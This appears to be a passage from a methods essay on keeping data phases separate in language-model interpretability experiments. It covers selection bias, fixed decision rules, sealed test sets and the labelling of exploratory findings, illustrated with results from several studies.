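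The researcher can calculate how much the filter might change a success rate. Suppose 85% of her lists are eligible and the direction succeeds on 80% of those. Its success rate across all lists would be 0.85 × 80% = 68% if it always failed on the ineligible lists, and 83% if it always succeeded on them. If only 30% of lists were eligible, the range would be 24% to 94%, and she could infer almost nothing about lists in general from the filtered score. She should report the share of lists that pass the filter in each phase, since it may be much lower for long lists.

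The order of the steps also matters. *ObserverBench* assigned prompts to banks before filtering them, and its filter used only the unmodified model. If the filter had used the effect of switching off heads, it would have kept the prompts on which the heads looked important, and the test could not have confirmed that the heads were important.

### Three other ways to divide the data

Dahiya and Blondin keep both names and templates separate across their data split. They studied a point early in training when Pythia models wrongly prefer the name that occurs twice in the sentence. They measured how much replacing the chosen heads' outputs with averages raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's. For a stricter measure, the correct name also had to gain on a third name that doesn't appear in the sentence.

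| Model | Heads that passed the first screening | Gain over the repeated name | Stricter measure clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, trained separately | 12 of 144 | 0.180 | No |
| 160M, official | 21 of 144 | 0.804 | Yes |
| 410M | 17 of 384 | 0.285 | Yes |
| 1B | 22 of 128 | 0.381 | No |

All four gains over the repeated name were clearly above zero. The stricter measure also improved in every model, but in two of them the interval included zero. Every head had passed the stricter measure during the first screening, so the selection data alone would have made the evidence look equally strong in all four models. Dahiya and Blondin limit their general conclusion to the weaker measure.

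The researchers also guarded against bias in their choice of checkpoint. They chose the one with the lowest accuracy, so selection bias could have made its accuracy look worse than it was. When they chose the checkpoint using one set of names and tested it with another, they arrived at the same one. For the official 160M model, accuracy at that checkpoint was 31.7% on the original prompts and 34.2% with new names and templates, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

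Khorasani and colleagues compared methods for changing a property in a model's activations, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and used probes to check whether the change had worked. Some of these methods also rely on a probe. If the same probe both guided and judged the change, a method could score well by exploiting that probe's errors. The researchers therefore fitted and tuned the methods on one split, trained the judging probes on a second, and reported results on a third. They call the second the validation-probe split, but they don't use it to choose between settings, so it isn't a SELECT phase.

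They also balanced that split so that the target property was nearly independent of an unrelated one, such as the grammatical number of another noun in the sentence. Otherwise, a probe for the subject's number could have relied on the other noun. Their final score, reliability, is high only if the target property changes and the unrelated one stays the same. On sentences from Wikipedia, their method scored 0.872 in a Llama model and 0.892 in a small Pythia model. The best of the three other methods scored 0.774 and 0.610.

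Khorasani and colleagues found that the probes used by the rival methods were only about 70% accurate on some tasks in the Pythia model, so they trained those probes on a larger share of the intervention split, which improved them. This unplanned change is no reason to distrust the comparison, because it stayed within the split reserved for fitting and helped the rival methods.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* has the simplest division, with one development set and one sealed test set, but the most detailed plan. It studies Ouro, a language model that passes a text through the same layers up to four times and could save computation by stopping early. The study compares a trained probe with Ouro's built-in stopping signal. Each needs a threshold, and the study has two rules for choosing it. The loose rule allows an accuracy loss of at most one point on the development data. The strict rule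 also requires the upper end of the loss's confidence interval to be at most one point.

| Selection rule | Computation saved by the probe | Saved by the built-in signal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 points |
| Loose | 33.7% | 35.9% | −2.2 points |

The selection rule therefore decided which method came out ahead. If the researchers had opened the test set before committing to one rule for the main comparison, they could have chosen a rule to support either conclusion. They adopted the strict rule after exploring the development data, where the probe had come out ahead under it. The sealed test confirms that the probe's lead holds on new questions, but it can't show that the rule was a neutral choice.

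The probe did worse on the two out-of-distribution benchmarks, which the study reports separately. Under the strict rule, stopping early lowered accuracy by 0.71 points on one, within the one-point limit, but by 3.26 points on the other, where the probe ended most questions after two passes.

### When the plan has to change

A researcher who finds a mistake in the plan before opening the test data can usually correct it without harm. In another experiment, *ObserverBench* meant to score a single choice of heads for every test prompt. An audit found that the scoring code allowed a different choice for each prompt, made with knowledge of that prompt's outcome. The study corrected the code before opening the validation or test results, without changing the prompts or predictions. If it had found the mistake after seeing the results, it would still have needed to correct it, but a reader could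 wonder whether an error that shifted the results the other way would have received the same attention.

A choice that stays open until the end is harder to judge. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds small learned changes to a model's activations so that it gives preferred answers more often. It compares this method with DPO, a common way of training a whole model on preferences. The changes can apply only while the model reads the prompt, or also while it writes the answer. Where the paper reports a single strength for the changes, the researchers chose it using validation data, but they report test results for both ways of applying the changes.

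| Test score (%) | DPO | Prompt only | Prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Llama: expected answer appears | 88.92 | 82.52 | 81.93 |
| Questions, Llama: exact answer | 43.99 | 64.65 | 0.00 |
| Summaries, GPT-J | 62.11 | 52.83 | 61.72 |
| Summaries, LION | 84.67 | 82.81 | 79.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method approaches DPO in both summarisation models. This is true of the better version in each model, with gaps of 0.4 and 1.9 points, but the better version differs between the models. The prompt-only version is 9.3 points behind in GPT-J, and the other version is 5.6 points behind in LION. Luck probably explains little of this, since there are only two versions and the differences are large. But a reader with a new model doesn't know which version to use. The paper reports both sets of scores, so the reader can at least see the problem.

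Their controls are a better model. To test whether their method picks useful heads, they compared its selection with three fixed random ones and reported all three results. In one Qwen model, the random selections scored 61.4%, 68.3% and 74.9%, while the method's scored 83.5%. With only one random selection, the method's advantage could have appeared to be anywhere from 9 to 22 points.

### What the separation costs

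Every additional phase leaves fewer items for the others. In the running example, this reduces precision only slightly. If the researcher used six pools of 80 nouns instead of four pools of 120, and still wrote 1,000 TEST lists, the standard error would rise from about 2.1 to 2.3 points, assuming a within-word correlation of 0.1. Precision falls much more when she can't generate new items. If she had only 400 expert-written questions, dividing them into two equal phases would give a standard error of 3.5 points in each, while dividing them into six would give 6.1 points.

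A phase with too little data can also make a claim impossible to establish. Before opening its test set, *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* calculated that 750 questions from one benchmark were too few to show that a method lost less than one point. Even if a method lost nothing, the upper limit on its loss would probably be between 1.3 and 1.9 points. As expected, the upper limit was above one point for every method the study checked on that benchmark. Because the protocol already included this warning, readers can tell that it was not an excuse invented afterwards.

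The bookkeeping takes time and introduces errors, such as the overwritten log and the incomplete hash record. It is probably excessive for a quick check of whether an idea is worth pursuing. The manifest and the written decision rule take the least work and prevent the most common problems, so a researcher with little time should start with those.

Keeping the phases closed is most frustrating when the test data reveal something new. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, a simple rule that needs no training did almost as well as the trained probe. The rule stops when the answer probabilities barely change from one pass to the next. It saved 23.8% of the computation, compared with 18.6% for the built-in signal. But the study singled out this rule because of its test score, and it describes the test set as "spent", so a firm claim that the rule beats the built-in signal would have to be tested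 on new questions. The researcher in the running example can prepare for this by making a fifth noun pool and leaving it sealed until she knows what she wants to test next.

### Exploratory work

Researchers who don't yet know what to test have to explore, and they may reuse data for this as long as they label the results as exploratory. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* labels its findings as confirmatory, planned but secondary, post hoc, or exploratory. A single comparison can have two labels. The paper discloses that the researchers had planned to compare the probe with the simple rule, but decided to emphasise the comparison only after seeing the result.

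Some of the most useful findings come from unplanned analyses. *ObserverBench* tested whether activations help to decide which of an AI assistant's requests to block when some exceed its permissions. A probe combined with the severity of each request reduced the average loss to 2.155, from 3.176 for a method that used only the requested action. After this result was known, *ObserverBench* added a control that replaced the probe with the model's own output scores for "block" and "allow". The loss fell to 1.744, almost the best possible value of 1.740, so the activations were unnecessary for this task. The control was unplanned, but its result counted against the study's own probe and was so close to the optimum that luck is an unlikely explanation.

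Another part of *ObserverBench* shows that exploration can also lead to a proper test. In this part, a method chooses which heads to switch off in GPT-2 to lower the correct name's lead by a target amount, and the loss is the average distance from that target. In an early comparison, a method that predicts the loss directly beat one that predicts the average effect, but switching off nothing would have beaten both. The unmodified model had also failed its accuracy check, scoring 86.7% when 90% was required. *ObserverBench* reports both failures and includes all the data.

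The follow-up used 512 new prompts, added the option of doing nothing, and set the target to 1 because the earlier data had looked most promising there. The direct method now passed both comparisons. A secondary analysis then used the same prompts for the other two targets.

| Target | Loss compared with predicting the average effect | Loss compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.4% lower | 46.2% higher |
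| 1.0 (confirmatory) | 18.5% lower | 10.9% lower |
| 1.5 | 10.7% lower | 28.6% lower |

The new prompts make the result at a target of 1 credible, even though earlier data suggested that target. They don't show that the method works at other targets, and at 0.5 it is clearly worse than leaving the model unchanged. A reader who saw only the confirmatory row could easily have assumed the method always helps.

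Labels help readers only if they stay with the result. A finding marked "exploratory" in the body of a paper may appear without that word in the abstract or in someone else's paper. The researcher can reduce this risk by stating, in the same sentence as the finding, which data she used to arrive at it and which she used to test it. If she used the same data for both, the finding is still a hypothesis to test on the next noun pool.
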